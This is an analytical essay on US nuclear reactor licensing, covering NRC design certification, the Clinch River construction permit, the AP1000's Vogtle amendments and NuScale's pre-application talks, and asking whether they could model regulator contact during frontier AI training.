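# NRC pre-application engagement and design certification, and whether they offer a model for regulator contact during frontier AI training

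## How the NRC decides on a reactor before it is built

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. Building or running a commercial power reactor in the United States requires a license, and developers usually begin talking to the agency's staff years before applying. This pre-application engagement consists of meetings, draft papers and reports, most of which bind neither side. But the NRC can give formal answers early on a site, a calculation method, or a complete reactor design that no customer has ordered yet.

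Early, staged contact of this kind is appealing for AI models still in training because a regulator who first sees a finished product can only accept it, refuse it, or demand changes when they are most expensive. It is much less clear whether the reactor procedure is a good model, since it relies on a licensing power, extensive technical rules, and a specialist staff that took decades to build. Much depends on what each step of the procedure settles.

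### The agency and its legal standard

Until the 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress separated these roles in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, as the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains. The NRC took over regulation, and the Department of Energy now handles promotion.

The NRC requires a plant to offer "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", in the wording of the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023). This standard requires neither certainty nor zero risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the statute behind the phrase, sets no numerical threshold for either reasonable assurance or adequate protection, so the NRC determines what they mean through its regulations and its decisions on particular plants. The NRC must also promote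 the common defense and security and protect the environment.

In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for safety improvements beyond that level. The same distinction applies when the agency orders changes to existing reactors. It can order a change if adequate protection requires it or, failing that, if the change's benefits justify its costs.

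The applicant has to make the case for a reactor, and NRC staff mostly examine analyses and test data that the applicant produces. The National Academies put the NRC's own fees for an operating or combined license at many tens of millions of dollars, and the applicant's tests, analyses and paperwork at many hundreds of millions. Because the NRC depends on what the applicant hands over, the rules carry penalties. Under eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, the current text of one of the main sets of licensing rules, anyone who deliberately gives the NRC information they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate risks enforcement action. Companies also may not punish an employee for reporting a suspected violation to the agency.

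### Who does what in a review

The NRC's staff do most of the work. Staff engineers and scientists read the application, question the applicant and write the safety evaluation, which contains their findings and any limits or conditions. The staff also carry out an environmental review, because federal law requires every agency to study the environmental effects of what it proposes to do.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of technical experts independent of the NRC staff, separately reviews the same application. Section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act requires it to review and report on every construction permit application, and the NRC publishes the report except where security classification prevents it. The committee has no vote on the permit, but it has influence because the commissioners must overrule it publicly.

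Up to five commissioners lead the NRC, and the president appoints them with the Senate's consent. They set policy, direct the staff on new or contentious questions, and hear appeals.

Outsiders can take part through two kinds of hearing. In a contested hearing, someone whose interests a project affects disputes a specific safety, security or environmental point before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges who work for the NRC. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners and then, potentially, to a federal appeals court. In a rule of 3 November 2026, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) summarizes, the NRC sorted these disputes into three tracks by complexity. It expects most cases to take roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest to take under six. The tracks apply to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026.

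The mandatory hearing takes place even if nobody objects. Congress required it in 1957 because it distrusted the Atomic Energy Commission's double role, but did not specify its form. For a long time the NRC used the hearing to check its own staff's work. After the staff finished their review, a presiding officer, at times the Commission itself, examined whether the review had been sufficient. That practice ended as a matter of policy on 8 June 2026. The staff are now to hold the hearing about 30 days after they accept an application. A facilitator runs it, members of the public may speak for up to five minutes at a time, and the staff accept written comments for another two weeks.

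The NRC defends the change by arguing that the old format gave the public no chance to speak, and that another formal check is unnecessary because the staff already consult the advisory committee and the commissioners on significant questions. The advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert objects in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* that the new hearing happens before any safety review exists, produces no findings and binds nobody. Both descriptions fit the policy, which gives the public an early chance to speak but removes a late check on the NRC's staff.

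That makes the advisory committee more important than it was, but its role may shrink too. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the House of Representatives passed one bill to change the committee's role and another to drop the mandatory hearing for certain applications when no affected party asks for one. Congresswoman Harshbarger said the first bill would direct the committee toward issues that are novel, significant for safety and directly related to reactor design (House Energy Subcommittee, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*).

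### Three sets of rules

The NRC's regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and people in the field refer to each licensing route by its part number.

Part 50 is the oldest route and has two steps. The developer first obtains a construction permit and then, usually while building, applies for an operating license, which it needs before it can load fuel. Every commercial power reactor in the country except Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia was licensed this way. For the permit, NRC staff review the site closely but need only a general description of the reactor. Under Section 50.35, the applicant must describe the main safety features, identify any that still need research, and set up a research program to resolve the open questions. The NRC must then find reasonable assurance that those questions will be resolved before construction ends and that the plant can run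 on that site without undue risk. The permit therefore lets the developer start building before the design is finished, but the developer accepts the risk that the NRC will demand extensive rebuilding of a nearly complete plant at the second step.

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire shows how badly the second step could go. Its owners received a construction permit in 1976 and finished the first reactor in 1986. Massachusetts, whose border lies a few miles away, refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the NRC could not allow full-power operation without an acceptable emergency plan. The lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had borrowed heavily for a plant that was not yet earning revenue, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1988. The NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990.

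The NRC adopted Part 52 in 1989 to bring such decisions forward. Its main element is the combined license, which covers both construction and operation and sets in advance the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) that the finished plant must satisfy. A developer can also obtain other approvals beforehand and cite them in its application. Under the rule of issue finality, the NRC will not reexamine a matter resolved in one of these approvals without significant new information. An approved reactor design would not have settled the dispute at Seabrook, which was about evacuating the beaches and towns. But an early site permit can cover emergency preparedness, and a combined license would at least have forced the dispute to begin before the owners had spent the money to build the plant.

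| Approval | Where the rules are | What the holder gets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Parts 50 and 53 | Permission to build | Final design details; permission to operate |
| Operating license | Parts 50 and 53 | Permission to load fuel and run the plant | Later changes that the NRC may order |
| Limited work authorization | Parts 50 and 53 | Permission to drive piles and lay foundations early | The permit or license for the plant itself |
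| Early site permit | Parts 52 and 53 | Approval of a site, with or without a chosen reactor | The reactor design; most construction; operation |
| Standard design approval | Parts 52 and 53 | Staff approval of a final design or major portions of it | The commissioners and licensing boards may take a different view |
| Design certification | Parts 52 and 53 | Approval of a complete design by federal regulation, for use at many sites | The site and the company that will run the plant |
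| Manufacturing license | Parts 52 and 53 | Permission to make reactors in a factory | Installation, which needs a licensed site |
| Combined license | Parts 52 and 53 | Permission to build and, once the plant meets the set criteria, to operate | Proof that the plant meets those criteria |

Early approval gives a developer more certainty but less freedom to change the design. The National Academies note that a certification, a design approval and a combined license each tend to freeze the design at an early stage, and that fixing problems found later, in detailed engineering or on the building site, may need separate regulatory approval. They suggest building a first plant under Part 50, correcting the problems found during construction, and only then seeking certification under Part 52 for the copies. This seems sensible for a design that a vendor hopes to sell many times, but it does little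 about the Academies' other concern, that under either route the developer spends heavily before it knows whether the NRC will find some feature unacceptable.

Many of the requirements in Parts 50 and 52 were written for light water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. A company with a sodium or molten salt design has had to ask for exemptions from rules that made no sense for it. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act required the NRC to write a framework for any kind of reactor by the end of 2027. The NRC published that framework, Part 53, on 30 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

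Developers can use Part 53 or either of the two older routes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than either. It is "risk-informed", meaning that the protection required against each accident depends partly on the accident's estimated likelihood and severity. It is also "performance-based", meaning that the rules state a safety result and leave the developer to show how its design achieves it. The types of permit hardly change. The relevant subpart, eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, contains the same construction permits, certifications and combined licenses.

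All of these texts are likely to change. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) reported a 553-page proposed rule in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes a smaller amendment to Parts 50 and 53 that lets applicants use test results from reactors they have demonstrated in Department of Energy or Department of War programs. Applicants must still identify where the commercial plant differs from the demonstration reactor.

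### One application, from filing to permit

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, wants to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River in Tennessee. The BWRX-300 is a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. TVA got an early site permit for the location in 2019 and later applied for a construction permit under Part 50, so it is using parts of two licensing routes.

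TVA submitted its preliminary safety analysis report, which contains its technical argument, in May 2025. NRC staff first checked whether the application was complete enough to review. Staff docket an application that passes this check, which starts the formal review but does not decide whether the reactor is safe. They accepted TVA's application in a letter dated 9 July 2025, and Nuclear News' *NRC dockets TVA's Clinch River construction application* (2025) gave December 2026 as the expected end of the review. The NRC schedule allowed until April 2026 for the environmental work and until November for the safety work.

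After an application is docketed, the NRC staff's review consists mostly of asking questions. In an audit, staff read the calculations and test records behind the application, either at the applicant's offices or through an online reading room, and talk to the engineers who produced them. Audits help staff understand the application and find gaps in it, but staff cannot base a finding on a document they have only viewed in an audit. If they need the document to support a finding, the applicant must formally submit it. Staff ask for such information through a request for additional information, a written question whose written answer becomes part of the official record. Weak answers lead to more questions, which can delay a review by months. If the NRC has already approved a developer's method in a topical report, which it reviews separately, the developer can cite that approval instead of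 justifying the method again.

The staff completed an advance version of the safety evaluation in December 2025, and the NRC (2026) released the final environmental statement on 1 April. A subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had taken up the project by August 2025, and the committee finished its review in June 2026. Its letter, *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), supports the permit and lists what is not yet known.

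Some of the gaps are large. The BWRX-300 has no pumps to push water through its core and relies on natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Few reactors of this type have run, so the committee found too little operating data to validate the stability calculations and left confirmation to tests during startup. Three separate cooling trains remove heat after a shutdown. The committee thought it highly unlikely that all three would fail together, but it pointed to the loss of a similar system at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, and TVA promised to describe the backup in its operating license application. The staff had not even finished reviewing the vendor's overall method for arguing that the plant is safe, because they had decided that they could evaluate the permit application without completing that review.

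The NRC can leave a question open in June 2026 because TVA needs a second NRC approval before anything dangerous happens. A reactor under construction contains no fuel, so a mistake found at this stage would cost TVA money but wouldn't hurt anyone.

Staff published their safety evaluation the same month, well before the November date, and recommended that the commissioners grant the permit, according to Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026). The mandatory hearing took place in Oak Ridge on 13 August. The NRC (2026) presented it as the first use of the new format for an advanced reactor and as a way to involve people earlier. However, it took place 13 months after docketing, when the staff had already reached their conclusion. The NRC approved the permit in September, 14 months into the review (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's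 First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). TVA still needs an operating license before it can load fuel.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and no one can specify its finished behavior in advance the way an engineer specifies a plant. In the planning stage, the developer chooses an architecture, gathers data, reserves computing hardware and trains small models to forecast how a large one will perform. During pretraining, thousands of processors spend weeks or months adjusting the model's numerical parameters until it predicts text, and often other kinds of data, well. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favor whatever scored highly. The training run is all the computation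 from pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that it can test or return to. Employees often start using the model for coding and research before the public hears of it. The developer may release the model as a chat application, through paid access for other companies' software, or as parameters that anyone can download. In practice the stages overlap, and developers often keep training a model after releasing it.

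## AP1000: certifying a design by regulation

Design certification relies on a reactor vendor's ability to describe its product in detail years before anyone builds it, which an AI developer cannot do. The NRC has certified seven designs, each in its own appendix to Part 52.

Westinghouse's AP1000 is the only certified design that has led to working reactors in the United States, so it is the only full trial of certification so far. It is a pressurized water reactor of roughly 1,100 megawatts. Its "passive" safety systems use gravity, evaporation and natural circulation to cool the core for three days after an accident, without pumps or operators. The two AP1000 reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4, entered commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, according to POWER Magazine's *Westinghouse Files to Update AP1000 Design Certification*.

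### From application to appendix

The AP1000 began as a smaller reactor, the AP600, which the NRC certified in December 1999. No utility ordered an AP600, and its certification has since expired. Westinghouse enlarged the design to make its electricity cheaper, reused much of the AP600's test program, and applied for certification of the AP1000 in March 2002.

A vendor seeking certification must describe the plant in enough detail for the NRC to judge its safety. Because there is no site yet, the vendor assumes limits on site conditions such as earthquake strength and wind speed, and each later buyer must show that its site falls within them. The vendor also prepares a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how they would unfold.

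When the commissioners revised Part 52 in 2007, they disagreed about how much of this assessment the NRC should receive. A late change to the draft required only a description. In a vote recorded in the NRC's *Final Rule to Update 10 CFR Part 52* (2007), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan objected that the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards needed the assessment itself and should not have to "traipse off to the applicants' facilities" to read it. The final rule still requires only a description and the results.

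NRC staff reviewed the AP1000 by questioning Westinghouse and consulting the advisory committee, much as they later did with TVA at Clinch River, and completed a favorable safety evaluation in September 2004. That would have been enough for a standard design approval, but a certification also required the NRC to write a regulation. It published a proposed rule in April 2005, took public comments, and issued the final rule in January 2006, nearly four years after Westinghouse had applied.

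The extra step matters because a regulation binds the NRC as well as the vendor. When a utility applies for a combined license and cites a certified design, the staff do not review that design again, and opponents cannot challenge it in the license hearing. Anyone who objects has to comment while the NRC is writing the rule, or petition the agency to change it afterwards. But the NRC may write the rule before anyone has proposed a site for a plant, so the people who will live near one, and have the strongest reason to object, may not yet know they are affected.

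### What the regulation fixes, and who can change it

Appendix D to Part 52, which certifies the AP1000, is only a few pages long. It gives legal force to the design control document, in which Westinghouse describes the plant over thousands of pages. The NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes the history of the design control document and the agency's efforts to control changes to it.

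The document has two main layers. The NRC both approves and certifies Tier 1, which contains general descriptions of the design, the ITAAC, the assumed site limits, and the requirements for connecting the standard plant to equipment that each buyer designs. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, much like the safety analysis report in a Part 50 application, and the NRC approves it without certifying it.

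Some passages in Tier 2 carry an asterisk. The NRC invented this category, Tier 2*, to keep Tier 1 short while still requiring owners to ask before they changed certain details. A plant's owner must clear a different hurdle for each kind of information:

| Part of the AP1000 document | What the owner needs in order to change it at one plant |
|---|---|
| Tier 1, apart from the ITAAC | An exemption from the regulation |
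| ITAAC | An exemption and a license amendment |
| Tier 2* | A license amendment, although some items become ordinary Tier 2 once the plant reaches full power |
| Tier 2 | The owner's own evaluation, and a license amendment only if the change meets one of several criteria |

The Tier 2 criteria resemble those that older plants have long used under Part 50. The owner asks, for example, whether a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the chance that safety equipment fails. If the answer to every such question is no, the owner can make the change and keep a record.

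Issue finality also restricts the NRC, which can change the certified information for every plant only through a new rulemaking and on one of seven grounds. These include ensuring adequate protection, correcting a material error in the design, making a safety improvement large enough to justify its cost, and making the plants more alike. McGaffigan warned in 2007 that the standardization provision then before the commissioners might block necessary changes discovered during "first-of-a-kind engineering and construction". He wanted the rule to allow changes that made plants safer, more reliable or more efficient to build, and experience at Vogtle later justified his concern about the first plant.

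### Certifying a process

Certification assumes that a vendor can finish a design before it has a customer, which made little sense for some parts of a plant. When the NRC reviewed the first candidates for certification in the early 1990s, digital electronics were changing so fast that a control system specified then would have been obsolete before a utility could install it. Engineers also could not complete the final stress calculations for piping without details of components that no one had bought yet.

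The NRC therefore accepted design acceptance criteria in place of finished design detail. For a digital protection system, the vendor described how its engineers would specify, program and test the system, and stated the criteria their work had to meet at each stage. These criteria became part of the ITAAC. The NRC could certify the design with the electronics unfinished, license a plant, and check the completed system before the owner loaded fuel.

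The objection is that the NRC had certified a process rather than a design. Two teams could follow the same approved process and produce different protection systems, one with a serious flaw. The arrangement also weakened outsiders' position. They could comment on the rule and contest the license only before the system was designed in detail. Afterwards, they could argue only that the finished system failed to meet criteria the NRC had already accepted.

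The NRC still had to find the criteria satisfied before the plant could run, so it kept its power to refuse. How reassuring this is depends on whether checking the finished item can reveal what the design review would have caught. For piping it largely can, because engineers can calculate the stress in a pipe and compare it with a code limit. Software is harder to check, because tests cover only some of the conditions it will meet and a record of careful work does not prove that the program is correct. Design acceptance criteria are therefore the part of certification closest to AI training, where a developer can set the process in advance but not the result.

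Unfinished areas of the design also lacked finality. Chairman Dale Klein supported a provision in the 2007 rule that let a vendor complete those areas by amending its certification. Otherwise, he argued, the NRC would have to consider the same design questions each time it licensed a plant. Westinghouse was about to use that provision.

### The shield building

Westinghouse applied to amend the AP1000 certification in May 2007, 16 months after the NRC had issued it. The company wanted to replace some of the design acceptance criteria with completed design work, correct and improve many other parts of the plant, and widen the range of permitted sites. The 2006 certification covered only plants on hard rock, so it did not cover Vogtle, which stands on deep soil.

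The worst dispute was about the shield building. Its thick cylindrical wall surrounds the steel containment vessel and protects it from storms and flying debris, and its roof holds a large tank of emergency cooling water. The NRC had certified a wall of conventional reinforced concrete. Westinghouse now proposed to build most of it from factory-made modules, each made of concrete between two steel plates. The change would speed up construction and help the plant satisfy a new NRC requirement that vendors analyze the crash of a large aircraft.

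In October 2009 the staff told Westinghouse that it had not shown that the new wall could withstand the loads it had to bear. Westinghouse strengthened the design and tested sample modules, but in November 2010 John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, formally declined to concur with the staff's evaluation. One type of module had broken abruptly in a test, and Ma argued that a wall made of it could crack suddenly under an extreme load, whereas a more ductile wall would bend. His colleagues replied that Westinghouse would use this type only where it expected low stresses, and that the wall as a whole was strong enough. The advisory committee agreed with his colleagues.

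The NRC published the proposed amendment for comment in February 2011. The Fukushima accident began two weeks later, and many commenters asked the agency to pause until it understood what had happened. The NRC continued and issued the amended rule in December 2011.

In the shield building episode, the 2006 approval stayed final until Westinghouse itself needed to change the design. The NRC could then examine the new version in full and require more work. The dispute delayed the utilities that had relied on early approval. Vogtle's owners had applied for combined licenses in March 2008, while the design was still changing, and could not get them until the NRC certified the amended design. The NRC approved the licenses in February 2012 by four votes to one. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented because he wanted a binding commitment to make any changes the NRC required after Fukushima.

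### Nearly 200 amendments

The licenses took effect on 10 February 2012, and construction soon exposed a different problem. The NRC had approved drawings and descriptions that no American builder had yet tried to follow. Whenever these proved impractical or inconsistent, Southern Nuclear, the license holder, had to work out which tier the affected text belonged to and whether it needed permission to change it.

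The NRC counts nearly 200 license amendments during construction, some with exemptions. In *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Kelli Roberts, who managed the ITAAC at Vogtle, counted 215 approved licensing actions for the two units between 2012 and 2022, or about one every two and a half weeks. That larger figure includes exemptions and permissions to use alternative engineering standards. Neither figure includes the Tier 2 departures that Southern Nuclear could make based on its own evaluation.

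Many of the approved changes had little to do with safety. Westinghouse and the NRC had marked one entire document, including its bibliography, as Tier 2*, so Southern Nuclear needed a license amendment to edit the bibliography. The NRC now thinks the AP1000 document contains far too much Tier 2* material. The two most recently certified designs, South Korea's APR1400 and the first NuScale plant, contain none.

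According to Roberts, the NRC took an average of 223 days to decide on an amendment for Vogtle. The fastest decision, which clarified an ITAAC about components inside the reactor vessel, took 52 days. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024) gives a more favorable account, though the agency was assessing its own work. The staff almost always decided by the date the licensee had requested, and the report concludes that regulation caused no unnecessary delay. Both accounts can be true, because an owner who has to ask seven months in advance must plan its engineering around the answer, even if the answer arrives on time.

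Southern Nuclear repeatedly asked for an easier procedure. In 2014 it proposed to handle all Tier 2* changes under the looser Tier 2 process, then withdrew the request. In 2016 the NRC reclassified the Tier 2* material on fire protection. The NRC went further in September 2018, six and a half years after licensing, when much of the construction was done. It let the company use the Tier 2 process for Tier 2* changes, with nine extra criteria to identify the important ones.

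The NRC concluded that the departures from the standard design did not significantly reduce safety, and it never thought them important enough to write into the rule for other plants, so none of this means that the original safety review was poor. The agency appears to have certified too much detail before anyone had enough experience to know which details would last. A less detailed certification would have needed fewer amendments, but it would also have settled fewer questions.

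### Proving that the plant matches the paper

Each ITAAC entry states a commitment about the design, an inspection, test or analysis to check it, and the result that counts as a pass.

One AP1000 entry concerns the water tank on top of the shield building. After a severe loss of cooling, water from this tank must run down the outside of the steel containment vessel and carry heat away. The owner must open each of the three parallel flow paths and measure the flow at several tank water levels. The entry gives a minimum flow for each level. To close the entry, Southern Nuclear ran the test, compared the measured flows with the minimums, and sent the NRC a closure notification that summarized the basis for its conclusion.

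The staff reviewed every closure notification and independently inspected a sample of the underlying work. Southern Nuclear also described in advance how it meant to satisfy open ITAAC, so the staff could object before a test took place. This was necessary because the wording of the ITAAC had caused trouble. Nist and Lopez-Santiago found that some entries used undefined terms, set overly restrictive criteria, or failed to explain how to perform the check. The company and the NRC then had to work out the meaning of wording they had both accepted years earlier.

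There were also too many entries. Unit 3 had 875 when the NRC issued its license, and Southern Nuclear persuaded the agency to consolidate or remove duplicates until 398 remained. Inspectors had chosen particular entries to observe in person, and they wasted time keeping track of them as the construction schedule changed. Nist and Lopez-Santiago recommend that inspectors on future projects sample safety-related work as it happens instead of following a fixed list.

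Outsiders have one last opportunity to request a hearing, but the threshold is high. They must make an initial showing that the plant has not met, or will not meet, one of the acceptance criteria, and explain what this would mean for public health and safety. A complaint that the criterion itself is too weak does not qualify. The commissioners denied one group's hearing request for Vogtle 3 in June 2020, according to a later NRC review of its hearing procedures.

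Southern Nuclear told the NRC on 29 July 2022 that it had completed every entry for Unit 3. Five days later the agency found that the plant met all of its acceptance criteria and allowed it to operate. The same step took about four years at Seabrook. Emergency planning caused that delay, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of certification, but Part 52 worked as Congress and the industry had hoped at the end of a project. The NRC could finish in five days only because of earlier work, including the 143,000 hours its inspectors had spent on the two units by the middle of 2022.

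Certification gave the owners less protection against ordinary construction risks. Vogtle 3 and 4 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. The owners of two more AP1000s, at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. The NRC had already decided that the basic design was safe enough, and nobody succeeded in reopening that question at Vogtle. But the NRC could not establish in advance whether contractors could build the plant as drawn, and the owners spent much of the money working that out during construction.

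### The 2026 proposal and the renewed certification

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. The NRC (2026) responded as part of the licensing overhaul it proposed on 1 July 2026. Under the proposal, the agency could no longer require changes to a certified design simply to make plants more alike. It could still require them on the six other existing grounds, which include ensuring adequate protection and correcting material errors.

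This is a modest restriction, and Vogtle offers little reason for a stronger one. The nearly 200 amendments there came from Southern Nuclear's requests, and the order is about changes that the NRC demands. Most of the proposal in fact deals with changes that owners want to make:

- An owner could depart from the design descriptions in Tier 1 without asking, unless the change met one of the criteria that now apply to Tier 2.
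- AP1000 owners could treat Tier 2* material in the same way, during construction as well as operation.
- A change to an ITAAC would still need a license amendment, but no longer an exemption as well.
- Once a plant had reached full power, its owner could apply the Tier 2 process to whatever remained of Tier 1.

The NRC would also stop considering whether an exemption makes a plant less standard. One reason it gives is that it never refused a Vogtle exemption solely on this ground. That is weak evidence, because a rule can discourage owners from requesting exemptions that the agency would refuse. The NRC's better argument is that neither it nor an applicant can easily judge whether a change makes a plant less safe just by making it different from others.

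Southern Nuclear's complaints were milder than the case now made for relief. At a public meeting in September 2023, its staff said that the Tier 2* requirements were "not overly burdensome", although the company would have liked a similar change process for all its plants. In July 2024, with both units running, the company went further and asked the NRC to remove the special status of Tier 1 and Tier 2* from its licenses. The NRC replied that this was a policy question for the commissioners, and the company withdrew the request.

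The proposal is stricter than the current rules in one respect. When owners evaluate changes to severe accident equipment, they now apply a special test only to features that deal with a molten core after it has escaped the reactor vessel. NRC staff pointed out in 2012 that, in the worst case, this gap might let an owner permanently take other severe accident equipment out of service without asking the NRC first. The detail in Tier 1 has usually prevented this, so loosening control over Tier 1 would make the gap more dangerous. The NRC therefore proposes to extend the test to all severe accident features.

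The NRC had not finalized the proposal by late November 2026. In October it finalized the narrower rule on demonstration reactor data, which it called "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Until the broader rule takes effect, the existing tiers still apply to a new AP1000 owner.

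That owner would at least start with a better document. In April 2026 Westinghouse submitted a revised AP1000 design control document and asked the NRC to adopt Vogtle 4, as built, as the standard plant. Vendors must normally wait until their certification is closer to expiring, so the NRC granted an exemption in July (World Nuclear News, *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule*, 2026). In October the agency updated and renewed the certification through 2066. *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026) reports that the new version incorporates applicable changes from the Vogtle amendments, so future applicants will not need separate approval for them. They will still need the NRC's approval for their site and security arrangements, and a license to build and operate.

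Twenty years after the NRC first certified the AP1000, Westinghouse has ended up with the sequence the National Academies suggest, in which later plants copy a corrected first plant.

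## NuScale: eight years of talks, a certified design and a second application

NuScale Power, a company in Oregon, began talking to the NRC in 2008 and applied for design certification on December 31, 2016. NRC staff therefore had more than eight years to learn about an unfamiliar reactor before the formal review began. If early contact helps uncover problems early, it should have done so here.

The reactor grew out of work at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. Each module is a small pressurized water reactor with its core and steam generators in a single vessel. A close-fitting steel containment surrounds the vessel, and the module stands mostly underwater in a pool. One building could hold up to 12 modules, each producing 50 megawatts of electricity. Natural circulation moves the cooling water, and the safety systems need no electric power.

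### What the early talks settled

NuScale first planned to apply for certification in 2010, according to its February 2008 letter to the NRC, *Intent to Submit Design Certification Application in 2010*. In 2010 it was still working on a 45-megawatt version and expected to apply in 2012, according to IEER (2023), a research institute critical of nuclear power. The talks also paused briefly in 2011, according to the dates in the NRC's *Pre-Application Information for the NuScale US600 Design*. NuScale ran short of money that year after federal securities regulators accused the head of its main investor of fraud. The engineering company Fluor then bought a controlling stake.

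Much of the later contact dealt with places where the design did not fit the NRC's rules. In July 2012 NuScale sent the agency a gap analysis that identified where the company planned to depart from the usual ways of complying. The NRC wrote a review standard specifically for this reactor.

Control room staffing is a good example of a question suited to early discussion. The NRC's staffing table did not cover more than two reactors run from one control room, and the rules required an operator at the controls of every fueled reactor. In September 2015 NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run all 12 modules. The NRC (2023) eventually wrote that staffing level into the certification rule, so a buyer would not need an exemption. Emergency power was a similar question, because the rules assumed a plant needed it. NuScale submitted a topical report to justify doing without it, and the NRC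 approved the report in December 2017.

NuScale could use its basic concept to explain both of these departures. Early discussion was much less useful for equipment that the company had not finished designing.

The emergency cooling system depends on five valves. When they open, steam escapes from the reactor vessel into the containment, condenses, and flows back to the core. Each valve has a smaller block valve that keeps it shut while the reactor is at high pressure, because opening too early could damage the fuel. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) reports that NuScale's design description at the initial pre-application meetings did not include the block valve. When NuScale applied, it still lacked the test results and engineering evaluations that the NRC staff needed. Tests during the review led to many design changes, which required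 time and money that neither side had planned for.

The staff also had to ask the commissioners whether the safety analysis must assume that a block valve might fail to close. In July 2019, more than two years into the formal review, the commissioners told them it did not have to.

### What the talks and the review cost

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, used NuScale as its main example of early contact going badly. In *Industry Issues Guidelines for Advanced Reactor Regulatory Interactions*, NEI complained that the talks had taken more than eight years, cost $12 million in NRC fees and been "not as effective as desired". It proposed that developers write a regulatory engagement plan setting out what they intend to bring to the NRC and when.

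The fees were small for eight years of contact. Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, reports 43,000 hours of NRC staff time at a cost of more than $11 million. That is about 5,000 hours a year, or the work of roughly three full-time employees. The total is about a quarter of the average for six design certifications, which was 179,395 hours excluding pre-application work.

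The formal review was more expensive. Near the start, Marc's *NuScale Applies for first SMR license with U.S. NRC* put the expected cost at $45 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI)'s *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) put the NRC's original forecast at $40 million. NuScale had incurred more than $28 million in the first 14 months and now expected the review and rulemaking to cost $55 million to $65 million. With the earlier $12 million, the total would reach $67 million to $77 million. NEI thought this was far too much for a plant with a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. It accused some NRC staff of demanding detail they didn't need and going back over matters they had already approved.

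NEI was not neutral, and its report credited a NuScale executive as a significant contributor. But the NRC's own staff later accepted part of the criticism. They had been slow to notice that they were exceeding their internal cost estimates, and they had sometimes sent NuScale written questions when reading its calculations first would have been quicker. They had also divided the review among many specialist branches, so engineers did not always know how much their part mattered to the plant's overall safety.

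The staff attributed other costs to the unfinished application. NuScale had not completed the required piping design when it applied, and it made substantial changes throughout the review. It also asked for 60 days to answer each written question, twice as long as the NRC had proposed, and met that deadline only about 70 percent of the time. The staff kept a list of 29 especially difficult issues, some of which arose because the design or its supporting evidence was incomplete.

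This explanation seems stronger than NEI's for the problems that took longest to solve, because faster meetings before 2016 could not have produced test results for a valve that NuScale was still redesigning. NEI's criticism is more convincing about routine parts of the review, where the staff's own account describes avoidable work.

NRC fees were a small part of NuScale's costs. In a 2021 letter, NuScale said that developing the application and getting it through review had cost more than half a billion dollars. Based on its earlier forecast, at most about 15 percent of that would have gone to the NRC. The share can be much lower in the early years. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) cites an unnamed small-reactor developer that had spent about $300 million on its design and only $4 million on NRC fees. Much of the rest pays for engineering that a developer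 would need anyway. NuScale argued that some of its spending was unnecessary because the NRC could have relied more on later quality checks, engineering codes and ITAAC. The NRC staff replied that they had relied on such checks in places, but that certification still required a safety finding on the design itself.

### Three questions left for the buyer

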